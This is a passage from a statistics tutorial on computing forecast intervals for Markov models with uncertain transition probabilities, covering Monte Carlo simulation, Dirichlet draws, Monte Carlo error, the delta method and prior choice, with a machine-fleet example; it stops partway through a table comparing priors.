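# Forecast intervals from Markov models with uncertain transition probabilities: Monte Carlo methods and their calibration

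## What does a Markov model forecast, and what is uncertain about it?

A Markov model describes how units move between a small number of states over time. The units may be patients who are healthy, sick or dead, companies with high or low credit ratings, or countries at peace or at war. Each possible move has a transition probability, the chance that a unit makes that move in one period. Applying these probabilities to the current distribution of units over the states gives a forecast of the distribution one period ahead, and repeating the calculation gives forecasts for later periods. Forecasters usually have to estimate the transition probabilities from limited data, and errors in the estimates lead to errors in the forecast. One way to express this uncertainty is a forecast interval, a range of values with a probability attached. Analysts often compute the interval by Monte Carlo simulation.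 They run the model thousands of times, each time with a different plausible set of transition probabilities, and derive the interval from the spread of the results.

The Markov model is the most frequently used model in health economics, according to *Modelling epidemiological and economics processes*. Health economists use it to project survival and costs under rival treatments. Banks use Markov models to project how borrowers will move between credit ratings and into default, and ecologists use them to follow plants and animals through their life stages. Singer and Spilerman's *The Representation of Social Processes by Markov Models* lists uses in sociology, from occupational mobility to juvenile reoffending. *Large Scale Automated Forecasting for Monitoring Network Safety and Security* (2018) applies Markov models to computer networks, and *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction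 for Markov Processes* (2026) applies them to countries that move among four states.

### From counts to a forecast

Suppose an engineer inspects a fleet of machines once a month and records each one as working, worn or failed. Nobody repairs them. Two consecutive inspections of the same machine give one observed transition, and the engineer sorts the transitions by starting and ending state.

| State this month | Working next month | Worn next month | Failed next month | Total |
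|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 88 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Worn | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The engineer divides each count by its row total to get the transition matrix P, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one month. Each row sums to 1. These probabilities are maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed data most probable. Anderson and Goodman (1957) worked out the theory of such estimates in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*.

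| P | Working | Worn | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Worn | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is not based on counts. Nobody repairs a failed machine, so failure is an absorbing state, one that a unit cannot leave. Worn machines do not repair themselves either, so the zero in the second row also marks an impossible transition, which statisticians call a structural zero. If none of the 100 transitions out of the working state had ended in sudden failure, that cell would also be 0, but it would be a sampling zero, a transition that could have happened and did not. Dividing by row totals does not distinguish the two kinds. *Imprecise Transition Matrices for Markov Cohort Models* (Iskandar, 2026) points out that it turns every observed zero into a probability of zero. States with very little data pose a similar problem. Under the counting rule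 in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2009), a state with no recorded departures gets a probability of 1 of staying put, so a state that no unit visited looks absorbing.

The matrix relies on two assumptions. The first, the Markov assumption, is that the next move depends only on the present state, so a worn machine has a 25% chance of failing next month whether it wore out last month or a year ago. The second is that the probabilities stay constant from month to month. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Cohort State-Transition Models in R*, Alarid-Escudero, Krijkamp and colleagues (2020) use constant probabilities in their teaching example but note that most problems in health care call for probabilities that change with time. Anderson and Goodman provided tests of both assumptions.

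The forecast itself takes very little work. Statisticians call the group of units under study a cohort. Write x(t) for the row of numbers that gives the share of the cohort in each state at month t. Then

x(t+1) = x(t)P.

A fleet of new machines starts at x(0) = (1, 0, 0). After one month the shares are (0.88, 0.10, 0.02). After two months the failed share is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ 0.063, the sum of the machines that had already failed, the working ones that fail suddenly and the worn ones that fail. After ten months about 28% of the fleet is working, 17% is worn and 55% has failed.

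This is a plug-in forecast, which treats the estimated matrix as if it were the true one. Once the engineer has filled in P, the rest is arithmetic, and the forecast looks equally certain whether the counts came from 140 transitions or 140,000. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) warns of this unwarranted precision and of conclusions that the available information does not support.

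### Three kinds of uncertainty

The forecast is uncertain first because the engineer does not know P exactly. Another 100 transitions out of the working state might have left 84 machines working, or 91. Singer and Spilerman make the same point about social surveys, where each repetition would yield a somewhat different matrix. This is called parameter uncertainty, and its usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. For a proportion p estimated from n observations, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which gives 0.032 for the estimate of 0.88. The worn row has only 40 transitions, and its failure probability of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.068. The sudden-failure probability of 0.02 is based on two events, and its standard error of 0.014 is 70% of the estimate. Halving any of these standard errors would take four times as many observations.

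Even if the engineer knew P exactly, the machines would still move between states by chance. *Markov Chain Monitoring* (2018) assumes that the matrix and the starting distribution are both known, and the number of items in each state after one step still has a variance. Iskandar (2018), in *A theoretical foundation for state-transition cohort models in health decision analysis*, derived a general formula for a continuous-time version of the model. If n units start in the same state, and each has probability q of being in a given state at time t, the number in that state has mean nq and variance nq(1−q). The mean is the ordinary cohort forecast, so x(t) contains averages over all possible outcomes. For 50 new machines, the expected number still working after ten months is 13.9, with a standard deviation of 3.2. This is process uncertainty, and further study of old inspection logs doesn't reduce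 it. It matters less in a larger fleet, because chance differences between machines average out.

That averaging depends on machines failing independently. A contaminated batch of oil could ruin forty of them in the same month, and P does not account for this. This is an example of structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself. It also includes whether three states are enough, whether a machine's history matters, and whether the probabilities change with the seasons. A longer log or a bigger fleet would not correct a wrong structure. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* suggests comparing the results of models with different structures. This shows how much the choice of structure matters, but only among the models compared.

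*Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick, 2012), a report on good practice in health modelling, calls process uncertainty "stochastic" or "first-order" and parameter uncertainty "second-order". It distinguishes both from heterogeneity, which means differences between units explained by known characteristics, such as a patient's age or a machine's make. The report also draws an analogy with regression, reproduced in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, in which process uncertainty corresponds to the error term, parameter uncertainty to the standard error of a coefficient, and structural uncertainty to the choice of equation.

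A forecaster can easily simulate one kind of uncertainty and believe the others are covered. Ermini Leaf (2017), in *Unified Method for Markov Chain Transition Model Estimation Using Incomplete Survey Data*, describes large health simulations that move artificial people between states at random to generate many possible futures, all from a single best estimate of the parameters. Those futures differ only through process uncertainty. *Modelling temporal dynamics of suicidal ideation and behaviour* (2026) measures process and parameter uncertainty separately. It measures parameter uncertainty with the bootstrap, re-estimating each transition probability on 100 random resamples of the participants. It measures the unpredictability of the next state with entropy, scaled so that 0 means a certain outcome and 1 means that all next states are equally likely. On that scale the engineer's working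 machines score 0.38 and the worn ones 0.51, and both scores would stay above zero even if the engineer knew every probability exactly.

### How an error grows with the horizon

An error in a transition probability enters the forecast again at every step. No machine returns to the working state, so the share still working after t months is 0.88^t. Shifting 0.88 by one standard error either way gives 0.848 or 0.912. The resulting forecasts differ little after one month, at 85% and 91%, but after ten months they are 19% and 40%.

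A small error δ in a staying probability p changes the forecast pᵗ by about t·pᵗ⁻¹·δ. With p = 0.88, an error of one percentage point grows to 3.2 points at ten months. The error relative to the forecast keeps growing in proportion to t. The error in percentage points peaks at around eight months and then shrinks, because after several years hardly any machine is still working under either value of p. Forecast errors tend to increase with the horizon for nearly all methods (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*), but in a model with an absorbing state they eventually stop growing in percentage points.

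Chains without an absorbing state behave differently. For a chain with two states, 0 and 1, *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) gives the probability of being in state 1 after h steps as π + λʰ(Y − π), where Y is the present state, π is the long-run share of time in state 1, and λ is a persistence parameter between 0 and 1. As h grows, λʰ goes to zero, and so does the effect of any error in λ. An error in π has weight 1 − λʰ, which rises towards 1, so the accuracy of the forecast at long horizons depends mainly on the estimate of π.

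### Two intervals for two questions

The appropriate range around the 28% figure depends on the question. A manufacturer may ask what fraction of such machines keeps working for ten months on average. The answer is an interval for the expected share, which reflects only parameter uncertainty. The owner of 50 machines may ask how many of them will be working in ten months. This requires a prediction interval, a range for the outcome actually observed, which must reflect process uncertainty as well.

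Let q be the true expected share and n the size of the fleet. The variance of the observed share is the variance of q, which comes from not knowing P, plus the average of q(1−q)/n, which comes from chance. For the share of machines working after ten months, the approximate standard deviations in percentage points are as follows:

| Fleet size | From process uncertainty | From parameter uncertainty | Both together |
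|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The two intervals nearly coincide for 5,000 machines, but for 50 machines they differ enough that confusing them matters. The coverage of an interval is the fraction of cases in which it contains its target quantity, and an interval is calibrated if its actual coverage matches the stated one. A 95% interval for the expected share, misused as a prediction for 50 machines, would contain the outcome roughly 90% of the time. More data makes this coverage worse. With 10,000 transitions out of the working state instead of 100, the interval is still valid for the expected share, but it narrows to about two percentage points either side and would contain the outcome for the 50 machines only about a quarter of the time.

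For a single machine, a range of shares makes little sense, and the natural prediction is a set of states. A working machine will be working or worn next month with probability 98%, and still working with probability 88%. No set of states has a probability of exactly 95%. Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, give a similar example with six levels of air quality, in which the probabilities of the candidate sets jump from 91% to 98%. They propose choosing the set first, then estimating its probability and putting a confidence interval around that probability. The interval then describes uncertainty about the probability rather than about the future state.

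Published work often calls both ranges "confidence intervals". Chatfield reserves that term for fixed but unknown parameters and prefers "prediction interval" for future values, but notes that a well-known forecasting textbook calls intervals for future values "confidence intervals". *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a prediction interval in regression as a confidence interval for an individual value. The energy forecaster Tao Hong, in *prediction interval confidence interval* (2014), attributes the confusion to statisticians and economists following different standards. The label is therefore weak evidence of what a published interval includes, so readers have to check whether the calculation included the chance movement of individual units.

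Confidence intervals and credible intervals also differ in what their stated probability means. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* defines a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This does not mean that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. A 95% credible interval can be read that way, because Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to the unknown value itself, but it requires a starting assumption about which values are plausible. The two kinds of interval are generally indistinguishable when the sample is large and the starting assumption is flat, as *Dose–Response Relationship of Prenatal Mercury Exposure and IQ* notes before labelling its own Bayesian intervals "confidence intervals". Two sudden failures are too small a sample to assume that the intervals for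 a probability estimated from them will agree.

### Why analysts simulate

If the forecast were a linear function of the transition probabilities, the analyst could calculate a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard deviations in either direction. For the expected share of machines working after ten months, this method gives 8% to 48%. That share is the tenth power of the staying probability, so a better method is to raise both ends of the staying probability's 95% interval, 0.816 and 0.944, to the tenth power, which gives 13% to 56%. The linear method puts both ends too low because it treats the tenth power, which is a curve, as a line.

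The comparison was possible only because the working share depends on a single probability. The failed share depends on three: the chance a of sudden failure, the chance b of wear and the chance c that a worn machine fails. After two months the failed share is a + (1 − a − b)a + bc, and after ten months it is a polynomial of the tenth degree. The errors in a and b are also linked, since the entries in each row of the transition matrix must sum to 1. The interval for the failed share therefore can't be calculated from a pair of endpoints.

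The same curvature affects the central forecast. In general x(t) = x(0)Pᵗ, with P raised to the power t, and the average of Pᵗ generally differs from the average P raised to the same power. If the staying probability is equally likely to be 0.848 or 0.912, the average forecast at ten months is close to 30%, against 28% from the single value 0.88. *Large Scale Automated Forecasting for Monitoring Network Safety and Security* raises the matrix of average probabilities to the required power, which is quick but ignores this difference. Simulation avoids the approximation because each draw, meaning one random set of plausible transition probabilities, gives a complete matrix that the computer raises to the tenth power exactly.

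## How does simulation turn uncertain probabilities into an interval?

For the engineer's fleet and a horizon of ten months, the simulation works like this:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain row of the transition matrix. The distribution describes which values are plausible given the evidence.
2. Draw one complete matrix P from these distributions.
3. Run the model to the horizon, which means calculating x(10) = x(0)P¹⁰.
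4. Store the result of interest, such as the failed share.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, say 1,000.
6. Sort the stored results and read off the percentiles. With 1,000 results, the 25th and the 975th are the ends of a 95% interval.

These steps also apply outside Markov models. Measurement laboratories use them to carry uncertainty through any formula, and a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) gives almost the same list. Health economists call the procedure probabilistic sensitivity analysis. According to *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis in cost-effectiveness models* (Hatswell, Bullement and colleagues, 2018), many of the agencies that assess new treatments require it, including those in the UK and Canada.

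Step 4 can store any quantity computed from the matrix. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Transdimensional Markov Chain Monte Carlo Using Discrete Markov Models* (2017) stores the long-run share of time spent in each state. The states are competing statistical models, and a search algorithm jumps between them. The share of time it spends on each model estimates that model's probability, and drawing many transition matrices gives the uncertainty of that estimate.

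Step 6 also requires choosing where to put the interval's limits. The usual choice is to cut off 2.5% of the results at each end. *What will make a difference?*, a forecast of the need for general practitioners and of their supply, used the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of 1,000 runs. JCGM also describes the shortest interval that holds 95% of the results. The two intervals differ when the results spread further on one side than on the other.

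### One draw, followed through

The engineer's log has 88, 10 and 2 transitions out of the working state, and 30 and 10 out of the worn state. Step 1 commonly uses the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that sum to 1. Its parameters can be the counts themselves, but many analysts first add a small number to each count, based on what they assumed before seeing the data. Larger counts keep the draws closer to the observed proportions.

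A computer draws a row from a Dirichlet distribution by generating a random number for each cell, from a gamma distribution whose mean is that cell's count, and dividing each number by their total. For the working row it might generate 83.5, 10.9 and 2.6, which add up to 97.0, so the row becomes 0.861, 0.112 and 0.027. For the worn row it might generate 33.1 and 8.7, which become 0.792 and 0.208. The structural zeros and the failed row stay as they are.

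| One draw of P | Working | Worn | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.861 | 0.112 | 0.027 |
| Worn | 0 | 0.792 | 0.208 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this draw, working machines become worn a little sooner than in the estimated matrix, but worn machines take longer to fail. After ten months, 22% of the fleet is working, 21% is worn and 57% has failed, compared with 28%, 17% and 55% in the plug-in forecast. The computer stores the 57% and draws the next matrix.

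Software packages for health models automate these steps. In the tutorial for one of them, hesim, simulated patients move through healthy, sick, sicker and dead states over 85 periods. The model draws the three uncertain rows of the transition matrix from Dirichlet distributions based on 900, 900 and 800 patients. Each draw also includes a relative risk for the treatment, estimated at about 0.8 with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.91. A draw has to include every uncertain input, including those, like the relative risk, that affect several cells of the matrix.

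Inputs without a distribution add nothing to the width of the interval. A tutorial for another package, heemod's *Probabilistic Uncertainty Analysis* (2025), models HIV patients in four states. It draws the first row of the transition matrix from counts of 721, 202, 67 and 10, and the chance of death in the third state from a sample of 40. It gives no distribution to the basic probabilities in the second row, including the 0.407 chance of moving to the third state, so the simulation treats them as known exactly. That does little harm in a teaching example, but a reader of a published interval would need the list of inputs to notice such a gap.

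### Moving the units at random

So far the simulation gives an interval for the expected share. A prediction interval also needs process uncertainty, and this takes an inner step. The computer replaces the matrix multiplication in step 3 with a simulated fleet:

1. Place 50 machines in the working state.
2. Each month, move every machine at random, using the probabilities in the matrix drawn for this run.
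3. After ten months, count the machines in each state.

With the matrix above, the first month might leave 44 machines working, 5 worn and 1 failed. In the second month, the 44 working machines might split into 37 working, 6 worn and 1 failed, while one of the 5 worn machines fails. The fleet then has 37 working, 10 worn and 3 failed machines. By the tenth month, 27 machines might have failed, although the expected number under this matrix is 28.5. The computer stores 27, discards the matrix and starts again with a new one.

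Without the outer step, every simulated fleet uses the estimated matrix, and the simulation includes only process uncertainty, like the kind Ermini Leaf describes. Leaving out the inner step instead gives parameter uncertainty only.

If all machines start in the same state and move independently, their numbers in the three states after ten months follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. When only the final counts matter, the computer can therefore calculate the tenth-month shares from the drawn matrix and assign the 50 machines to states in a single random step. *Markov cohort state-transition model* (Iskandar and Berns, 2022) derives this representation and uses it to compute the variance exactly, without simulation. The formula replaces the inner step, but the matrix still has to vary from run to run.

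The simulated fleet must be as large as the real one. This is easy to get wrong because many health models simulate individuals only to approximate the expected result. When people's histories are too complicated for matrix multiplication, the analyst simulates thousands of people per run and averages them. A larger simulated population is always better for this purpose, because it leaves less process uncertainty in the average. *Cost-effectiveness of AI-enhanced breast cancer screening in Iran* used 10,000 women per run because larger numbers hardly reduced the fluctuation further. The model was run 1,000 times with different inputs. The spread of those 1,000 averages reflects almost only parameter uncertainty, so it would be far too narrow as a prediction for the next 50 patients of one clinic.

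The double simulation requires a lot of computation, here ten million simulated lives. Fenwick, Roberts and Briggs, in *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis in Microsimulation Models*, sought the best balance between the number of parameter draws and the number of individuals simulated for each. O'Hagan, Stevenson and Madan (2007) reduce the computation with analysis of variance, which splits variation into its sources. If each run averages n individuals, the variance between run averages is the parameter variance plus the process variance divided by n. The variation among individuals within each run gives an estimate of the second term, and subtracting it leaves the parameter variance, so an analyst can use fewer individuals per run. O'Hagan and colleagues also give formulas for the best sample sizes.

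A prediction interval doesn't need this balancing. One simulated fleet per matrix is enough, because each run then produces one possible future, and the forecaster wants percentiles of those futures. For a fixed amount of computing, simulating a fleet from a new matrix is more useful than simulating a second fleet from an old one.

### An example with an exact answer

A two-state model can be solved by hand, so we can check what a simulation should find. Suppose another type of machine survives each year with probability p and otherwise fails permanently. A Beta(90, 10) distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet, describes what the engineer knows about p. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.030, which is roughly what an engineer would know after observing ten failures in 100 machine-years. The expected share of machines that survive ten years is q = p¹⁰.

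The density of a Beta(α, β) distribution is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1−p)ᵝ⁻¹. Multiplying it by pᵏ produces the shape of another beta distribution, with α + k in place of α. The average of pᵏ is then the ratio of the two normalising constants, which simplifies to a product of k fractions:

E[pᵏ] = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1).

For ten years this gives

E[q] = 90/100 × 91/101 × … × 99/109 = 0.365.

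The plug-in forecast is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, about 1.7 percentage points below the average over the plausible values of p, because it uses 0.9 for every year. The first fraction, 0.900, is the chance that a machine survives its first year. The second, 0.901, is the chance that it survives the second year given that it survived the first, and the tenth is 0.908. The fractions rise because each year of survival is a little more evidence that p is high, not because the machine has improved.

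The gap can be much larger in complicated models. Hatswell and colleagues reran a published model of a treatment for damaged knee cartilage. Its main output was the extra cost of gaining one quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by its quality. The model gave £25,961 with every input set to its best estimate, while the average over 250,000 draws gave £20,684. Such a gap may come from curvature in the model, or from entering the median of a lopsided distribution where the calculation needs the mean.

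The variance of q depends on the average of q² = p²⁰, which the same product with twenty fractions gives as 0.1464. The variance is therefore 0.1464 − 0.3654² = 0.0129, and the standard deviation is 0.114. Since q rises whenever p does, the ends of its 95% interval are the tenth powers of the beta distribution's 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These percentiles are 0.834 and 0.950, so the interval runs from 16% to 60%. A simulation with enough runs should give the same interval for the expected share.

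Now suppose the owner has 50 of these machines, and let N be the number still working after ten years. Its variance splits as it did for the engineer's fleet, but counted in machines instead of shares:

Var(N) = 50² × Var(q) + 50 × E[q(1−q)]
= 2,500 × 0.0129 + 50 × (0.3654 − 0.1464)
= 32.2 + 10.9
= 43.2, after rounding.

The first part is parameter uncertainty, which comes from not knowing p and makes up three quarters of the variance. The second is process uncertainty. The total standard deviation is 6.6 machines, whereas the plug-in forecast has a variance of 50 × 0.349 × 0.651 = 11.4 and so a standard deviation of 3.4.

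The full simulation would give a 95% interval of 7 to 32 surviving machines, while the plug-in version would give 11 to 24. If the Beta(90, 10) distribution correctly describes the engineer's knowledge, the narrower interval would contain the outcome only about 70% of the time.

Process uncertainty again matters less in a larger fleet, so the plug-in interval understates the total uncertainty even more. For 500 machines, the plug-in standard deviation would be 11, while the correct value is about 58.

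### Keeping each draw for the whole run

The computer must draw p once at the start of each run and use it for all ten years. A programmer can easily put the draw inside the loop over years by mistake, so that the survival probability is 0.91 in one year and 0.87 in the next. The code still runs and the average result looks reasonable, but the interval is much too narrow.

With ten independent draws in the example, the mean of the product p₁p₂…p₁₀ is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. The mean of its square is (90/100 × 91/101)¹⁰ = 0.12292, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.9²⁰ = 0.12158, leaves a variance of 0.00134. The standard deviation of the expected share is therefore 0.037, when it should be 0.114.

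| When the simulation draws p | Standard deviation of the expected share | Standard deviation of the survivors among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never (p stays at 0.9) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Once per run | 0.114 | 6.6 |
| Every year | 0.037 | 3.8 |

Redrawing p every year lets the errors partly cancel. If the engineer has overestimated p by two percentage points, the estimate is too high in all ten years and the effects add up, whereas ten separate draws would be too high in some years and too low in others. For small errors, the standard deviation of the total then grows with the square root of the number of years, so after ten years it is smaller by a factor of about √10, or 3.2, than if a single draw were used throughout.

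Redrawing p for every machine in every year is worse still. Each machine then survives a year with an overall probability of 0.9, independently of the others, so the number of survivors has exactly the plug-in distribution. The resulting interval is the same as if p were known.

The hesim tutorial avoids the mistake by sampling all parameters before running the entire model for each sample. Redrawing every year is appropriate when the probability really changes from year to year, for example with the weather. Even then, the long-run average of those probabilities remains uncertain, so the simulation should draw it once per run and hold it fixed. Demographers have long treated the two sources of uncertainty separately. Hoem (1972), in *Levels of Error in Population Forecasts*, discussed estimation errors, pure randomness, and random birth and death rates under different headings.

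### How many runs are enough?

Two analysts who run the same simulation with different random numbers will get slightly different intervals. This difference, called Monte Carlo error, comes from the random numbers rather than from the machines or the data, and more runs reduce it. For the average of M runs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √M. In the survival example with 1,000 runs, it is 0.114/√1000, or about 0.4 percentage points.

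The ends of the interval fluctuate more, because few results lie near them. With 1,000 runs, about 25 fall below the true 2.5% point, but this number varies between simulations with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 4.9. It could easily be 16 or 34. The reported 2.5% point may actually be the 1.6% point or the 3.4% point.

How far this moves the endpoint depends on how densely the results lie around it. If f is the density of the results at the percentile with probability a, the standard error of the estimated percentile is approximately

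√(a(1−a)/M) / f.

A thin tail has a small f and hence a large error. For the expected share surviving ten years, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows:

| Number of runs | Mean (37%) | Lower end (16%) | Upper end (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

For most forecasts, 1,000 runs would be enough, because an error of one percentage point at the end of an interval 44 points wide is harmless. But a cohort model this small takes so little computing that there is no reason to stop at 1,000, and with 10,000 runs the engineer could report whole percentages with little risk of being off by more than one. A 99% interval needs more runs than a 95% interval for the same precision, since only five in a thousand results lie beyond each end. The heemod tutorial uses 100 runs, which is enough to demonstrate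 the software, but a 2.5th percentile from 100 runs would depend on two or three draws.

Published analyses usually choose the number of simulation runs by convention. Hatswell and colleagues report that most use between 1,000 and 10,000 runs and present no evidence that this is enough. They tested these numbers on the knee-cartilage model by repeating the whole simulation 20 times. After 1,000 runs, all 20 averages were within £500 of the value from 250,000 runs, but only 12 were within £250. After 5,000 runs, 17 were within £250, and after 10,000, all 20 were.

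These figures concern the average, but Hatswell and colleagues warn that the edges of a distribution are less stable, and that even an average can stay steady for a while by chance and then drift. Checking only the average can therefore make an interval seem more stable than it is. *Cost-utility and budget impact analysis of herpes zoster vaccines in Thai patients* used 1,000 runs and judged them sufficient because average costs and benefits, and the curves showing the probability of cost-effectiveness, had stopped changing. That test is sensible for choosing between vaccines, but a forecaster who reports a 95% interval should apply it to the interval's two endpoints.

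Hatswell and colleagues propose adding runs until the Monte Carlo error can no longer change which treatment looks better value. In their example, the average net benefit of the treatment was −£120 after 500 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from −£687 to £447. After 1,000 runs it was −£426, with an interval from −£825 to −£27, and they stopped because the interval no longer included zero. Checking repeatedly makes it more likely that the interval will exclude zero by chance. This stopping rule also doesn't apply directly to forecasts, which may have no decision threshold. When the threshold is unknown, Hatswell and colleagues suggest a fixed tolerance, such as £500 either way, and a forecaster can similarly set one in percentage points.

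JCGM gives a procedure for deciding when to stop simulating that also checks the endpoints. For a 95% interval, the analyst runs the simulation in batches of 10,000 and calculates the mean, the standard deviation and both endpoints for each batch. The variation between batches gives a standard error for each of these four numbers, and the analyst adds batches until twice each standard error is below a chosen tolerance. The mean and standard deviation usually settle much sooner than the endpoints.

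For analysts who fix the number of runs in advance, JCGM recommends at least 10,000/(1 − 0.95) = 200,000 for a 95% interval. It also offers a more cautious interval, which with 100,000 runs extends from the 2,420th to the 97,581st sorted value instead of from the 2,500th to the 97,500th. This slightly wider interval contains at least 95% of the true distribution in 99% of such simulations. These numbers are stricter than most forecasts require because laboratories often need two reliable digits in their stated uncertainty.

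More runs can't correct a poor choice in step 1. If the distribution of p is too narrow, extra runs only make the estimate of the wrong interval more precise.

### The delta method

Before fast computers were widely available, forecasters calculated the variance of a prediction with a formula called the delta method, which is still useful. It approximates the model with a straight line at the estimated parameters. In the survival example, the slope of p¹⁰ at p = 0.9 is 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87. Multiplying the slope by the standard deviation of p, 0.030, gives a standard deviation of 0.116 for the expected share, close to the exact value of 0.114.

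The interval is less accurate, running from 12% to 58%, while the exact one runs from 16% to 60%. Both ends are too low, as they were in the straight-line interval for the engineer's working machines. Adding a second-order term, equal to half the second derivative times the variance of p, corrects most of the error in the centre. It raises the estimate from 0.349 to 0.366, compared with an exact mean of 0.365.

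With several uncertain probabilities, the method needs one slope for each, together with their variances and covariances. If g is the list of slopes and Σ is the table of variances and covariances, the variance of the forecast is approximately gΣgᵀ. The three-state fleet is a good case to try. Let s be the probability that a working machine stays working, b the probability that it becomes worn, and r the probability that a worn machine stays worn. The share of machines that have not failed after ten months is

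s¹⁰ + b(s¹⁰ − r¹⁰)/(s − r).

At the estimated values 0.88, 0.10 and 0.75, the slopes are 4.28 for s, 1.71 for b and 0.74 for r. The standard deviation of the failed share is then 10.8 percentage points, and the approximate 95% interval around the 55% forecast runs from 34% to 76%. For the single draw worked through earlier, the straight-line approximation gives a failed share of 58%, compared with 57% from the exact calculation.

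The calculation also shows where more data would help. The working row accounts for 78% of the variance and the worn row for 22%, even though the worn row has fewer observations. Simulation can give the same information, but only with extra runs that vary one row and hold the other fixed.

Within the working row, s and b tend to err in opposite directions, since a machine that didn't stay working has usually become worn. A worn machine has not failed yet, so the two errors partly offset each other. Ignoring their covariance would give a standard deviation of 15.7 points instead of 10.8. A simulation that draws s and b separately and assigns the remainder to failure also ignores their covariance, and it can produce a negative probability of failure. Drawing the whole row from a Dirichlet distribution avoids both problems.

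Whether a straight line is good enough depends on how much the model curves over the plausible range of the parameters. For a survival probability p over T periods, an error δ changes the forecast by

Tpᵀ⁻¹δ × [1 + (T−1)δ/(2p) + …].

The delta method keeps only the 1 in the brackets. It works when the second term is typically small, which requires (T−1) times the standard deviation of p to be small compared with 2p. In the example, the second term is 0.15 for an error of one standard deviation, which is enough to shift the interval noticeably. With a hundred times as much data, the distribution becomes Beta(9000, 1000) and the term falls to 0.015. The exact and delta intervals then both run from about 33% to 37%, and their ends agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

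For rare events, a symmetric interval can also include impossible values. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the engineer's sudden-failure probability of 0.02, for example, gives −0.007. The distribution of such a probability is lopsided, with a long tail towards higher values, so no symmetric interval describes it well. The delta method is therefore safest with large counts in every important cell, short horizons and forecasts well away from 0 and 1.

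Eaton (1971), in *Error and variance in the population prediction process*, discussed both the delta method and Bayesian methods for finding the variance of a prediction, using a population model he called unrealistic. In work on staff planning in the British Civil Service, Bartholomew, Hopes and Smith (1976), in *Manpower Planning in the Face of Uncertainty*, separated random error, estimation error, specification error and errors in the data. In their examples the largest error usually came from the specification of the parameters, and they considered sensitivity analysis, in which the planner tries out different values, the most practical response. A formula for estimation error alone, or a simulation that drew its matrices only from that error, would have missed much of the uncertainty in those forecasts.

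JCGM recommends settling doubtful cases by running both the formula and the simulation once. If the ends of the two intervals agree to the number of digits that matter, the formula is good enough for that problem and for sufficiently similar ones. When a model is so slow that only 50 or 100 runs are possible, the analyst can calculate the mean and standard deviation from those runs and assume a normal distribution to get the interval. The centre and width of this interval still allow for the model's curvature, but the interval cannot reproduce a lopsided shape.

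## Which prior suits observed transition counts?

To simulate the fleet, the engineer drew each row of the matrix from a Dirichlet distribution with the raw counts as its parameters. Bayes' rule explains why counts can serve as the parameters. It also shows that there are several other options, and that the raw counts fail whenever a possible transition has a count of zero.

### Adding weights to the counts

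A row of the transition matrix with m possible destinations has unknown probabilities p₁ to pₘ and observed counts n₁ to nₘ, which add up to n. If the transitions are independent, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, and their probability is proportional to ∏ pⱼ^(nⱼ), the product over all destinations.

The analyst also needs a prior, a distribution that describes which probabilities are plausible before seeing the counts. A Dirichlet prior with weights α₁ to αₘ has a density proportional to ∏ pⱼ^(αⱼ−1). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

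∏ pⱼ^(nⱼ) × ∏ pⱼ^(αⱼ−1) = ∏ pⱼ^(nⱼ+αⱼ−1).

The result, called the posterior, is another Dirichlet distribution, with nⱼ + αⱼ in place of αⱼ. Updating therefore means adding the prior weights to the counts, and *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* suggests thinking of the weights as fake counts. If the weights add up to A, the posterior mean of pⱼ is

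(nⱼ + αⱼ)/(n + A).

The posterior mean of each transition probability is a weighted average of the observed share nⱼ/n, with weight n/(n + A), and the prior mean αⱼ/A, with weight A/(n + A). Each probability has a beta marginal posterior with parameters nⱼ + αⱼ and n + A − nⱼ − αⱼ.

Three default choices are common. The uniform prior gives each state a weight of 1, which makes all sets of probabilities equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives each state one half. The third option, often called the Perks prior, shares a total weight of 1 among the states, so it carries the information of a single observation, as *Bayesian Analysis of Marginal Log-Linear Graphical Models for Three Way Contingency Tables* (2008) points out. With two states the Jeffreys and Perks priors are identical. For the engineer's working row, which has three, the posterior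 means are:

| Prior | Weight per state | Stays working | Becomes worn | Fails suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw counts) | 0 | 0.880 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Total weight of 1 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 0.102 | 0.023 |
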